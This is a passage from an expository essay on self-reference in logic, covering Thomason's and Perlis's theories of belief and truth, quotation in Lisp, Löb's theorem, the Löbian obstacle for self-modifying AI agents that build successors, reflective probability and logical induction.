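Richmond Thomason published a version for belief in 1980. It does not assume that Mary's beliefs are true, only that she thinks so. Suppose she believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and every logically valid sentence, and that she believes whatever follows by modus ponens from her beliefs. Suppose also that:

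- if Bel(⌜A⌝), then Bel(⌜Bel(⌜A⌝)⌝);
- Bel(⌜if Bel(⌜A⌝), then A⌝).

Let V be a sentence equivalent to "not Bel(⌜V⌝)".

1. Mary believes "if Bel(⌜V⌝), then V". (second condition)
2. From this, "not Bel(⌜V⌝)" follows as in the Knower, so she believes it.
3. She therefore believes V, which is equivalent to it.
4. Since she believes V, she believes "Bel(⌜V⌝)". (first condition)
5. Lines 2 and 4 give her contradictory beliefs, and so she believes every sentence.

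Our theory about Mary can remain consistent, but her beliefs become useless. The second condition is probably to blame. It covers even sentences that Mary does not believe, and it amounts to her thinking herself infallible, whereas a sensible person expects to be wrong about something. The condition sounds modest, because to believe something is to take it to be true, but Thomason's theorem gives us a good reason not to ascribe it to a believer. By contrast, we cannot easily drop factivity from an account of knowledge.

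### Restricting the axioms to ordinary sentences

Montague compared a modal logic with a theory that contains many more assertions. The operator version of factivity has one instance for each modal sentence. The predicate version also has instances for sentences such as U, which are not translations of any modal sentence. In 1986 the computer scientists Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed that these extra instances cause the inconsistency. If we admit only the instances that come from translating modal sentences, the predicate theory is consistent as long as the modal logic is.

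A simple model shows why this is safe when the modal sentences have no variables bound from outside. In the model, Know applies to exactly the true translations. Since a translation can mention other sentences only by quoting them, we can determine whether the shortest sentences are true first, and then move on to longer ones. Every admitted instance of factivity then holds, and Know applies to every translation that the theory proves.

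Restricting the axioms to translations of modal sentences excludes the sentences that made the predicate attractive. For example, "John knows something that Mary does not" applies the two knowledge predicates to a variable, so it does not translate any modal sentence. We can still write the sentence, but if Mary knows that John knows something she does not, the axioms no longer let us infer that he does. Grim describes the approach as limiting a predicate until it behaves like an operator.

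### Perlis's theories

Perlis wanted to keep all the sentences and change the principles instead. His theory of 1985 replaces schema T with

Tr(⌜A⌝) if and only if A\*.

We form A\* by moving each "not" in A inwards until it stands directly in front of a predicate, then replacing every "not Tr(⌜B⌝)" with "Tr(⌜not B⌝)". If A has no negated Tr after the first step, A\* is equivalent to A and schema T holds for A. Perlis proved that any consistent first-order theory can be consistently extended with names for all its sentences and the schema Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A\*. The theory must have a model with infinitely many objects, so that there are enough objects for the names to denote. He built up the extension of Tr in stages, as Kripke did, but treated everything outside it as not true, which preserves classical logic.

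The liar sentence L is "not Tr(⌜L⌝)", so the schema gives Tr(⌜L⌝) if and only if Tr(⌜not L⌝). A sentence and its negation cannot both be true, so neither is. The theory therefore proves not Tr(⌜L⌝), which is L itself. It thus proves L while also proving that L is not true, as one version of Feferman's KF does. Perlis accepts this drawback because Tr now means "grounded and true" in Kripke's sense.

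He imagines a robot, Sue, whom John tells that she can trust what Bill says. Bill then tells her that whatever John told her about Bill is a lie. With an unrestricted truth predicate, Sue would derive a contradiction as soon as she combined the two remarks. With the restricted schema, she finds that neither is true and can keep reasoning. Separate languages for Bill and John would not have helped, since she would have to translate both remarks into her own language to understand them.

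In *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (1986), Perlis announced consistent first-order treatments of knowledge and belief. One of his devices was to restrict necessitation for Know as he had restricted schema T for truth, but he later found that this stopped the reasoner from knowing many harmless theorems of the form "B or not B". His 1988 paper proposes two other theories.

The first, STAT, divides Montague's two assumptions between two predicates. Bel means "provable in this theory" and obeys necessitation. Know means "believed and true", with Tr as in the 1985 theory, and obeys factivity. Perlis proved that any consistent theory with this kind of truth predicate, but without Bel, can be extended in this way and remain consistent. The reasoner can know that the cat is on the mat or is not on the mat, but it cannot prove that it knows "V or not V", where V is again equivalent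 to "not Bel(⌜V⌝)".

Applying STAT to U raises another problem. U follows from factivity, so the reasoner believes U. It also follows from factivity that the reasoner does not know U. Since knowledge is true belief, the reasoner must conclude that U is not true. Perlis asks readers to imagine someone who believes that 1337 is prime and also that it isn't true that 1337 is prime. Under STAT, the reasoner is in this position about U, although only with "true" in the restricted sense.

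STAT also describes a fixed set of beliefs. If the program learns something new, Bel still means "provable in the old theory". Perlis gives an example of how self-knowledge can go out of date. An agent with exactly two beliefs cannot come to believe that it has exactly two, because that belief would be a third.

DYNA, the second theory, is meant for reasoners that learn. It starts from any consistent theory without Bel and adds any number of instances of "if Bel(⌜A⌝), then A" and "if A, then Bel(⌜A⌝)", provided that A does not contain Bel. The AI researcher Robert Moore gave the example "If I had an elder brother, I would believe that I had one." A program that finds no such belief can conclude that it has no elder brother. The consistency proof takes a model of the original theory and lets Bel apply to the sentences true in it. The added principles do not cover beliefs about beliefs. Perlis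 left open how many of these instances are consistent with the rule that the theory proves Bel(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A.

He did show that a stronger kind of introspection is impossible. Suppose a theory proves Bel(⌜A⌝) whenever it proves A, and proves "not Bel(⌜A⌝)" whenever it does not prove A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence V that the theory proves equivalent to "not Bel(⌜V⌝)". If the theory proves V, it proves both Bel(⌜V⌝) and "not Bel(⌜V⌝)". If it doesn't prove V, it proves "not Bel(⌜V⌝)", and so it proves V after all. The theory is therefore inconsistent, so no consistent reasoner of this kind can correctly tell, for every sentence, whether it believes that sentence.

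### Whether operators are safer

Perlis argued in the same paper that modal logic avoids the Knower only because it lacks self-reference. If we combine the operator Know with his restricted truth predicate, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence W equivalent to "not Know Tr(⌜W⌝)", or roughly "Mary does not know that this sentence is true."

1. Tr(⌜W⌝) if and only if W. (restricted schema)
2. Know Tr(⌜W⌝) if and only if Know W. (Mary knows line 1 and draws simple inferences)
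3. W if and only if not Know W. (from 2 and the choice of W)

From here, factivity and necessitation lead to a contradiction as before. Perlis concludes that adding this truth predicate makes S5, and even much weaker modal logics, inconsistent.

In line 1, Perlis lets us remove the quotation marks because the "not" in W stands directly in front of Know, not in front of Tr. But his 1985 consistency proof requires every sentence A\*, once true, to stay true as the extension of Tr grows. "Not Know Tr(⌜W⌝)" could be true at an early stage, when Tr applies to few sentences, and false later. So the theorem refutes one way of extending his schema to a modal language, not every combination of an operator with a Kripke-style truth predicate.

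Later work supports this reading. Halbach and the logician Philip Welch showed in 2009 that a necessity operator combined with a truth predicate of Kripke's kind can replace a necessity predicate. "All laws of physics are necessary" then becomes "for every x, if x is a law of physics, it is necessary that Tr(x)". We could similarly treat "everything Mary knows" as "every x such that Mary knows that Tr(x)". The operator then applies to a complete sentence, and the variable goes inside Tr. But this combination also has the limitations of Kripke's truth predicate.

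Perlis's other theorem about modal logic is less informative. It concerns an operator that carries out a substitution in a sentence and asserts the result. Such an operator leads to a contradiction by itself, without any axiom about knowledge.

Grim found a different way to give operators self-reference. Gödel's coding assigns a number to every formula, but a formula's code can also be a complete sentence, so that "Snow is white" might be the code of some other sentence. Grim adds to arithmetic a restricted kind of variable that stands for sentences and an operator that represents diagonalisation on the codes. The resulting system is consistent if the arithmetic is, but it has its own diagonal lemma: for every condition B that applies to sentences, there is a sentence G equivalent to B applied to the code of G. With suitable axioms about knowledge, the Knower paradox can be derived again.

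Grim anticipates the objection that his operator is really a predicate. He replies that we then cannot define an operator simply as something that takes a sentence and forms another. He is right about the grammar. But in his construction one sentence serves as a name for another, so the operator is used to make a claim about a sentence that is mentioned without quotation marks. The ordinary axiom "if Know A, then A" concerns the sentence that actually follows the operator, and his diagonal lemma does not by itself make that axiom inconsistent.

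### Quotation and evaluation in Lisp

Programmers have worked with a form of quotation since McCarthy designed Lisp in the late 1950s. Lisp programs are lists, and programs can take lists apart and build new ones, so a program can work on the text of another program or its own. An apostrophe marks quotation, and the function eval undoes it.

| Expression | Result | What Lisp does |
|---|---|---|
| (+ 2 2) | 4 | Adds two and two |
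| '(+ 2 2) | (+ 2 2) | Returns the quoted expression |
| (length '(+ 2 2)) | 3 | Counts the items in the quoted expression |
| (eval '(+ 2 2)) | 4 | Evaluates the quoted expression |
| (eval ''(+ 2 2)) | (+ 2 2) | Removes one of two levels of quotation |
| (eval '(= (+ 2 2) 4)) | T | Evaluates a quoted equation, which holds |

The programmer uses (+ 2 2) in the first row and mentions it in the third. In the last row, eval acts as a truth predicate, since it takes a quoted equation and returns T, Lisp's constant for true. The earlier call believes(me, 2+2==4) failed because it had no apostrophe to quote the equation.

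Lisp even lets us write a liar:

(defun liar (not (eval '(liar))))

This defines (liar) as the negation of the result of evaluating the quoted expression (liar). Evaluating (liar) therefore requires evaluating (liar) again, and so on until the machine runs out of memory. No contradiction results, because the expression never returns a value. Kripke's construction likewise leaves the liar sentence without a truth value.

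The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, argued that Lisp confuses use and mention. In general, Lisp returns what an expression refers to if that thing is inside the machine, and otherwise returns a simpler expression for it. Given (+ 1 2), it returns the numeral 3, because it cannot return the number itself. But given (car '(A . B)), which refers to the first item of a quoted pair, it returns that item, the symbol A, rather than a name for it.

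As a result, (+ 1 '2) gave 3 in every Lisp that existed when Smith wrote, although '2 refers to a numeral and we cannot add a numeral to a number. We also cannot tell from a result what the original expression referred to. Both 2 and '2 evaluate to 2, but 2 refers to a number and '2 refers to a numeral.

Smith's dialect 2-Lisp separates the two operations. Its processor only simplifies expressions, so the result always refers to the same thing as the original. Given (car '(A . B)), it therefore returns a name of the symbol A, not the symbol itself. Smith needed such distinctions for programs that reason about themselves. He grants that they often have no practical consequences, and they may look pedantic in ordinary arithmetic, where numerals and numbers correspond one to one.

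Such a program needs a description of what it is doing as well as a name for itself, and Smith required that the description be causally connected to the program in both directions. He compared this to someone who capsizes a canoe and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. That person needs a description of their own paddling, not of canoeists in general, and it must be able to change how they paddle. A third dialect, 3-Lisp, provides the connection through an infinite tower of processors, each running the one below. A program can run part of itself one level up, inspect and change the state of its own computation there, and then continue. Smith showed how to implement the whole tower with finite means. A 3-Lisp program can therefore obtain a description of its current state, whereas Bel in STAT keeps describing an old theory after the program has learned something new.

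William Farmer's logic CTT_qe, published in 2018, adds quotation and evaluation to Church's type theory, a logic that sorts expressions into types such as numbers, truth values and functions. A quotation ⌜A⌝ refers to a structure that represents the syntax of A, and the evaluation ⟦⌜A⌝⟧ has the same value as A. Evaluation works like a truth predicate when A is a sentence, but it also applies to other expressions, so evaluating the quotation of "2+2" gives the number four. The logic can therefore express the law of excluded middle in one formula: for every x that represents a suitable sentence, ⟦x⟧ or not ⟦x⟧. It can also state that an algorithm for rewriting formulas, such as one that differentiates them, gives a result with the right meaning.

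András showed that combining unrestricted quotation with its inverse leads to a contradiction, and evaluation is such an inverse. Farmer avoids the contradiction by restricting quotation to expressions that contain no evaluation. His logic thus resembles the lowest level of Tarski's hierarchy, in that we can use it to reason about the truth of ordinary mathematical sentences but cannot quote sentences that use evaluation.

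Variables still cause problems even with this restriction. The expression ⟦x⟧ contains no y, but if x refers to ⌜y+1⌝, the value of ⟦x⟧ depends on y. Farmer therefore had to restrict substitution into evaluations. He proved that his rules never lead from truths to falsehoods, but proved them complete only for formulas without evaluations.

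## Proof in place of truth

A program cannot define truth for its own language, but it can check proofs. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Whether a list is a proof depends only on how its sentences are spelled, which arithmetic can describe through code numbers. Let T be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. T's language has a formula for "some number codes a proof in T of the sentence A". We write this formula □⌜A⌝ and call □ the provability predicate.

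It is tempting to let □ do the work of Tr. To see how far this goes, we have to separate four claims that all sound like "A is established":

| Claim | How it treats A |
|---|---|
| A | Uses A |
| T proves A | Mentions A, in our metalanguage |
| T proves □⌜A⌝ | Mentions A, inside T |
| T proves "if □⌜A⌝, then A" | Mentions A and then uses it, inside T |

If T proves A, it also proves □⌜A⌝, because it can check the proof by calculation. It proves "if □⌜A⌝, then A" as well, since a conditional follows from its second half. But a sentence can be true without T proving it. If T is consistent, for example, "T is consistent" is true, but by Gödel's theorem T does not prove it. A theory can also prove □⌜A⌝ without proving A. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves 0=1" to Peano arithmetic gives such a theory. The new theory is consistent, because Peano arithmetic could refute the axiom only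 by proving its own consistency. It proves that Peano arithmetic proves 0=1, and therefore that the new theory does too, but because it is consistent, it does not prove 0=1.

The conditional "if □⌜A⌝, then A" is release with □ in place of Tr. In *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, Pudlák (2020) calls it the local reflection principle, because it deals with one sentence at a time. The uniform principle is the single statement that every sentence of a certain class is true if T proves it. It needs a truth predicate for the class, so by Tarski's theorem no theory can state it in its own language for all its sentences at once. The local principle doesn't need the word "true" because it uses A itself after "then".

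### Löb's theorem

Anyone who relies on T will presumably accept every instance of the local principle. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T itself proves an instance only if it already proves A. His theorem rests on three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □⌜A⌝.
- D2: T proves "if □⌜if A, then B⌝ and □⌜A⌝, then □⌜B⌝".
- D3: T proves "if □⌜A⌝, then □⌜□⌜A⌝⌝".

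D2 holds because we can join two proofs and add one step of modus ponens. D3 is D1 carried out inside T.

Suppose that T proves "if □⌜A⌝, then A". By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence C that T proves equivalent to "if □⌜C⌝, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

1. If C, then (if □⌜C⌝, then A). (diagonal lemma)
2. □⌜if C, then (if □⌜C⌝, then A)⌝. (D1, from 1)
3. If □⌜C⌝, then □⌜if □⌜C⌝, then A⌝. (D2, from 2)
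4. If □⌜C⌝ and □⌜□⌜C⌝⌝, then □⌜A⌝. (D2, from 3)
5. If □⌜C⌝, then □⌜□⌜C⌝⌝. (D3)
6. If □⌜C⌝, then □⌜A⌝. (from 4 and 5)
7. If □⌜C⌝, then A. (from 6 and the supposition)
8. C. (diagonal lemma, from 7)
9. □⌜C⌝. (D1, from 8)
10. A. (from 7 and 9)

C is Curry's sentence with □ in place of Tr. In Curry's paradox, release lets us infer C from Tr(⌜C⌝), and we can then prove "Santa Claus exists" without any premises. Here, lines 1 to 6 take us only as far as □⌜A⌝, and we need the supposition to get from there to A. A theory that proved every instance of the local principle would therefore prove every sentence.

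Gödel's theorem about consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If A is "0=1", the conditional "if □⌜0=1⌝, then 0=1" amounts to "T does not prove 0=1". So T proves its own consistency only if it proves 0=1. Löb's theorem also settles whether "This sentence has a proof in T" is true. If H is equivalent to □⌜H⌝, then T proves "if □⌜H⌝, then H", so T proves H, and H is true. Nothing comparable settles whether "This sentence is true" is true.

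The theorem holds for any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, and AI researchers often assume that belief satisfies them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that KD45, the usual counterpart of S5 for belief, becomes inconsistent once the language has self-referential sentences, just as S5 does. In KD45, an agent never believes a contradiction, so "if Bel(⌜0=1⌝), then 0=1" holds, and 0=1 follows by Löb's theorem. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency.

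Löb's theorem can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program called DupocBot(k), which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit k, that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects. When the program faces a copy of itself, both copies find such a proof and cooperate, for every sufficiently large k. This seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if its search succeeds. But the code provably implies that if there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, then they cooperate. From this, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives a short enough proof that they cooperate. So limiting the length of proofs is not by itself enough to avoid Löb's theorem.

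### A program that builds its successor

Suppose that a program M takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a successor N, which uses the same theory and follows the same rule. To prove that this is safe, M would like to reason about any action b as follows:

1. If N does b, then □⌜b is safe⌝. (from N's code)
2. If □⌜b is safe⌝, then b is safe.
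3. So if N does b, then b is safe.

M can establish line 1 by reading the code. Line 2 is an instance of the local reflection principle, so T proves it for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved line 2 for all actions, T would prove that every action is safe, including one that T also proves will flood a town.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors of its own design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. N can be another machine, or M itself after a change to its code. For example, the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code when its proof searcher finds a suitable proof about the change.

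M could avoid the obstacle by working out in advance everything N might do and proving each action safe, but then it would have little reason to build N. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require a solution to cover successors whose choices the builder cannot predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) adopt this requirement in *Understanding Trust*, calling it the Vingean Principle. Under this requirement, M has to trust N based on how N makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be.

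A programmer can give M an extra rule allowing it to switch on any program that uses T. This leads to no contradiction, and it does no harm if T is sound. But M would be relying on the programmer's judgement of T, and the rule would not help with a design the programmer had not considered.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers another possibility, which is to let N think but not act. M then only has to endorse N's particular judgements as they arrive, instead of declaring beforehand that all of them will be correct. For example, if N hands over its proof that b is safe, M can check it line by line and then has its own proof, so it doesn't need line 2. Similarly, a program that modifies itself can be restricted by putting some parts of its code off limits. Such restrictions seem sensible in any case, but M has to give up the independent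 successor it wanted to build.

### Descending theories

If T is consistent, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving every sentence of the form "if T proves A, then A", but does not prevent it from proving all such sentences about a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic together with the facts about machines and actions that M needs. We get T₁ by adding to T₀ every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A", and get Tₙ₊₁ from Tₙ in the same way. If M uses T₃ and N uses T₂, M can prove line 2, because "□" in that line now means "T₂ proves". N can build a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can build one that uses T₀, but the last program cannot use this method again.

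Each generation also loses some theorems. T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, but T₂ does not. Suppose a switch is safe unless a computer searching for contradictions in T₂ finds one. M can prove that the switch is safe to press, but N cannot, because its theory is weaker. N will therefore not press the switch, even if it is faster than M and better informed about the world.

A larger starting theory postpones the end. Let T_ω contain all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A program that uses T_ω can prove line 2 for any Tₙ, so it can choose a successor with any finite number of generations ahead of it, but the choice fixes that number. Theories beyond T_ω also run out eventually, because logicians index them with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

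The structure is much like Tarski's, with Tₙ₊₁ standing to Tₙ roughly as a metalanguage stands to its object language. In both cases the contradiction disappears because a predicate with one index does not apply to everything at its own level. A speaker can always move up to a higher index to call more statements true, but a program that builds successors has to move down with each one, and it starts with only as many levels as its programmer gave it. Nixon and Dean had trouble choosing indices that would cover each other's remarks, and two programs would have the same trouble if each had to verify the other's theory.

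Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions in which the sequence of successors never ends and no theory in it falls below a fixed strength. In simplified form, one of them adds to arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified number, and the following axiom for every formula F(x):

If κ > 0 and □⌜F(κ)⌝, then F(κ−1).

Here □ means provability in the new theory itself. The axioms hold trivially when κ is 0, so everything the theory proves is true when κ is 0. This makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and so on for every number. The theory is therefore consistent.

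Suppose M and N both use this theory, and each acts only when it has proved that the action is safe for κ steps. M can prove that N will act only on such a proof, so by the axiom N's action is safe for κ−1 steps. Switching N on takes one more step, which M can check directly, so switching N on is safe for κ steps, as M's rule requires. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.) Because N has the same theory as M, it can build a third program in the same way.

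But M cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the axiom for "0=1" would give "if □⌜0=1⌝, then 0=1", and by Löb's theorem the theory would be inconsistent. So M cannot rule out that "safe for κ steps" means safe for no steps. From outside M, we can see that its theorem is true whichever number κ stands for, so N is safe for as many steps as we like. M cannot draw this conclusion, because the argument relies on the soundness of M's own theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls the two constructions clever but remarks that they have "a nonstandard flavor". This seems fair, since to never run out, κ would have to be larger than every natural number.

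### Probabilities about probabilities

The obstacle concerns proof, which gives certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked what happens if a program instead assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities.

Let P assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence of a language that contains arithmetic and the symbol P. P must be coherent, which means that logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(⌜A⌝) = P(⌜A and B⌝) + P(⌜A and not B⌝). The axioms of arithmetic also get 1. We would like P to be right about itself, so the paper adds a reflection principle for all sentences A and all fractions a and b:

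If a < P(⌜A⌝) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜A⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

The outer P belongs to our description of the program, and the P inside the corner marks is a symbol in the program's language. If the program gives A the probability 0.7, it gives probability 1 to the statement that A's probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle does not require the program to give probability 1 to the statement that A's probability is exactly 0.7.

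This small concession prevents a new liar. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1".

1. Suppose P(⌜G⌝) < 1. Then P(⌜G⌝) is also less than some fraction b that is itself less than 1.
2. By reflection, the program is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < b, and so that P(⌜G⌝) < 1.
3. That is equivalent to G, so P(⌜G⌝) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
4. So P(⌜G⌝) = 1.

The program assigns probability 1 to G, and hence to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1. By reflection, it also assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(⌜G⌝) is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99, and so on. No two of these statements contradict each other, because there is always a number between each lower bound and 1. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, we could set a = b = 1, and the program would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is exactly 1, which contradicts G.

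G is false because its probability is 1, so the program is certain of a false sentence. But its error about the number P(⌜G⌝) is smaller than any positive fraction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. "Definition" is too strong, because a predicate that gives the value 1 to a false sentence is not a truth predicate, however accurate the program's beliefs about itself are. The paper does show that a program can describe its own degrees of belief as accurately as we like without contradiction, which Tarski's theorem had made look doubtful.

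The proof that such a P exists also depends on the strict inequalities. For any coherent assignment P, let the P′s be the coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement "a < P(⌜A⌝) < b" about P. We need a P that is among its own P′s. A fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees one, provided that the P′s vary with P without sudden jumps. This means that if a sequence of assignments approaches P, and we choose a P′ for each of them so that these approach a limit, the limit must be a P′ for P. The condition holds because a number strictly between a and b stays there when we move it slightly, whereas a number equal to 1 may not stay equal to 1.

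Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's post about the result, notes this. More fundamentally, no algorithm can compute such a P. A program that could calculate the probabilities to within 0.1 could sort all sentences into those above and those below one half. The theorems of arithmetic would be in the upper group and their negations in the lower one, but logicians have proved that no program can separate the two.

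The self-description is also odd if P is treated as a measure over possible worlds in which arithmetic has its ordinary meaning. The worlds where P(⌜G⌝) is above 0.9 but below 1 have measure 1, as do the worlds where it is above 0.99 but below 1, and so on. But no number is in all these intervals, so no world is in all these sets. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that such a measure still exists and is finitely additive, meaning that probabilities add up correctly for finitely many exclusive cases. They cannot add up correctly for infinitely many, because then the empty set of worlds common to all these sets would also have measure 1.

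### Axioms for type-free probability

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2022) gives axioms for probability, as Friedman and Sheard did for truth. Probability is type-free if it applies to sentences that are themselves about probability. The paper's basic theory, RKf, keeps classical logic and treats probability as a predicate Pr of sentences. It contains the usual laws for "not" and "or", and it requires a sentence of ordinary mathematics to have probability 1 if and only if it holds. A further rule lets us infer that Pr(⌜A⌝) = 1 once we have proved A. As with Montague's theorem about knowledge, we cannot consistently add that whatever has probability 1 is true. Unlike the factivity of knowledge, this principle is easy to give up, since a reasonable person can be certain of something false.

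The theory cannot prove that its own rule works. Suppose a consistent theory S that includes RKf proved, for every sentence, that if S proves the sentence, then its probability is 1. Take a sentence D equivalent to "□⌜D⌝ and Pr(⌜D⌝) ≠ 1".

1. By supposition, S proves "if □⌜D⌝, then Pr(⌜D⌝) = 1". So S proves "not D".
2. By the rule, Pr(⌜not D⌝) = 1, and so Pr(⌜D⌝) = 0.
3. From this and the supposition, S proves "not □⌜D⌝".
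4. A theory that proves everything if it is inconsistent, and that proves of some sentence that it has no proof, has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S is inconsistent after all.

So probability does not remove the obstacle for a program that needs a general guarantee. M can assign probability 1 to each theorem as it proves it, but it cannot prove that it will always do so. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open a weaker guarantee, that a sentence has probability 1 conditional on having a proof.

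RKf also rules out exact self-knowledge. We cannot consistently add the axiom that if Pr(⌜A⌝) = 1, then Pr(⌜Pr(⌜A⌝) = 1⌝) = 1. The refutation uses a sentence that resembles G and states that its own probability is not 1. Nor can we add the axiom that if a probability is below 1, then it is certain that it is below 1. We can add the converse of the first axiom, that if it is certain that A is certain, then A is certain. The consistency proof uses a model in which every sentence has probability 0, ½ or 1. These results explain why Christiano and his co-authors needed intervals.

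*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines the mathematical assumptions behind P by studying a well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If arithmetic could define such a probability function, it could define truth as having probability 1, which Tarski's theorem forbids. Gaifman and Snir had suggested that it is enough to define the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, since these determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, because scientific hypotheses are rarely so simple.

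They therefore replace truth in the axioms with provability, so that only theorems are required to have probability 1. Some of the probability functions can then be defined in arithmetic, but a program still cannot compute them. Provability, unlike truth, can be defined in arithmetic, but no program can decide in general whether a given sentence has a proof.

### Logical induction

No program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic, but a program can at least improve its probabilities over time. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016, works like a market. Each day an algorithm sets prices for finitely many sentences. At a price of 0.7, a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence holds costs 0.7 dollars. Garrabrant and his colleagues require only that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited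 amount. The traditional test is stricter and requires that no bookmaker can find bets that the reasoner will accept and is certain to lose. A bookmaker who has calculated more than the reasoner can always find such bets. An algorithm can compute the prices for each day, but not the limit they approach.

The market can also price liar sentences. For every day n, let Lₙ be equivalent to "the price of Lₙ on day n is less than 0.5". If the prices were repeatedly and noticeably below 0.5, those sentences would be true, and traders could profit by buying them. If the prices were repeatedly and noticeably above 0.5, the sentences would be false, and traders could profit by selling them. The prices therefore approach 0.5, whereas the guesses in the revision theory keep alternating between true and false.

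Demski and colleagues describe two problems this leaves unsolved. The early prices can be almost anything, so a program that made plans based on them would plan badly. The algorithm also cannot examine its whole state, because a sentence listing all of today's prices would be far longer than any sentence that has a price today. Likewise, a sentence cannot contain its own quotation, because the quotation would be longer than the sentence.

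### Tiling results since 2025

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would accept its own successors. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to change what that later self will do.

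They use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that would have looked best before the program made its observations. In one version, the program chooses a complete plan for all possible observations at once. If only behaviour affects the outcome, this program never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the program makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

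The other version makes a separate decision for each observation, and this can go wrong. Suppose somebody asks the program twice to choose between a red and a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, red is the better choice, and it ends up with $5. A program in this position would have a reason to modify itself.

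Where no such problem arises, the central argument begins with the assumption that the program can rewire itself today so that it will press green tomorrow.

1. Rewiring is worth as much as merely pretending to rewire, given that it will press green tomorrow anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best action today combined with the best action tomorrow.
3. That combination is worth no more than the best action today, given that tomorrow the program will do whatever is best.
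4. The program already knows that tomorrow it will do whatever is best. So rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

Line 1 is about a particular action, "press green", whereas lines 3 and 4 are about whatever fits the description "the best action". The program can reason about the best action without identifying it, just as Pat can know a number without knowing that it is Mary's. The proof marks this difference with quasi-quotation. The notation inserts the action into the sentence when the program considers a particular one, but leaves the description as it is when the program considers its decision rule. This is the only way the program can trust a choice that it cannot predict.

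Line 3 needs the strongest assumption, which is that the program estimates the value of tomorrow's choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best combination. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. Their theorem also covers only modifications that change a single later choice, and it nests expectations inside expectations, which requires a theory of self-referential probability. Christiano and his co-authors supply such a theory, but no program can compute it. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additions to logical induction would help, but they have not yet proved the theorem.

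Two papers take the obstacle as given. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with a weaker requirement, that a system trust its successor approximately and for a limited number of steps. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses self-referential programs, whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, to show that there are also limits on what an algorithm can decide when verifying a proposed modification. A stronger theory would get M past Löb's theorem for one more generation, but it would not make an undecidable question about programs decidable.

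## Programs that reason about their own utility functions

The program M switched on a successor only after proving that doing so was safe, so somebody had to specify what counts as safe. Many designs for intelligent programs use a broader standard, a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the program looks for actions that lead to high numbers. The program has to keep this function in its memory, so if it can change its memory, it can change the function. "Maximise your utility" can then mean several different things, as "true" did.

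### Function, text and record

Suppose a program values paperclips, so that an outcome with ten of them has the value 10. We need to keep four things apart:

- The utility function pairs each outcome with the number of paperclips in it. Like the number four, it has no spelling and no location.
- The utility text is the code that expresses this function, such as "return the number of paperclips". Another text could count full boxes of a hundred and add the loose ones. It would express the same function.
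- The utility record is the number that the machine stores after running the text.
- The expected utility of an action is an average over its possible outcomes. If the paperclip machine jams half the time and otherwise makes ten, switching it on has an expected utility of 5, although no possible outcome has the value 5.

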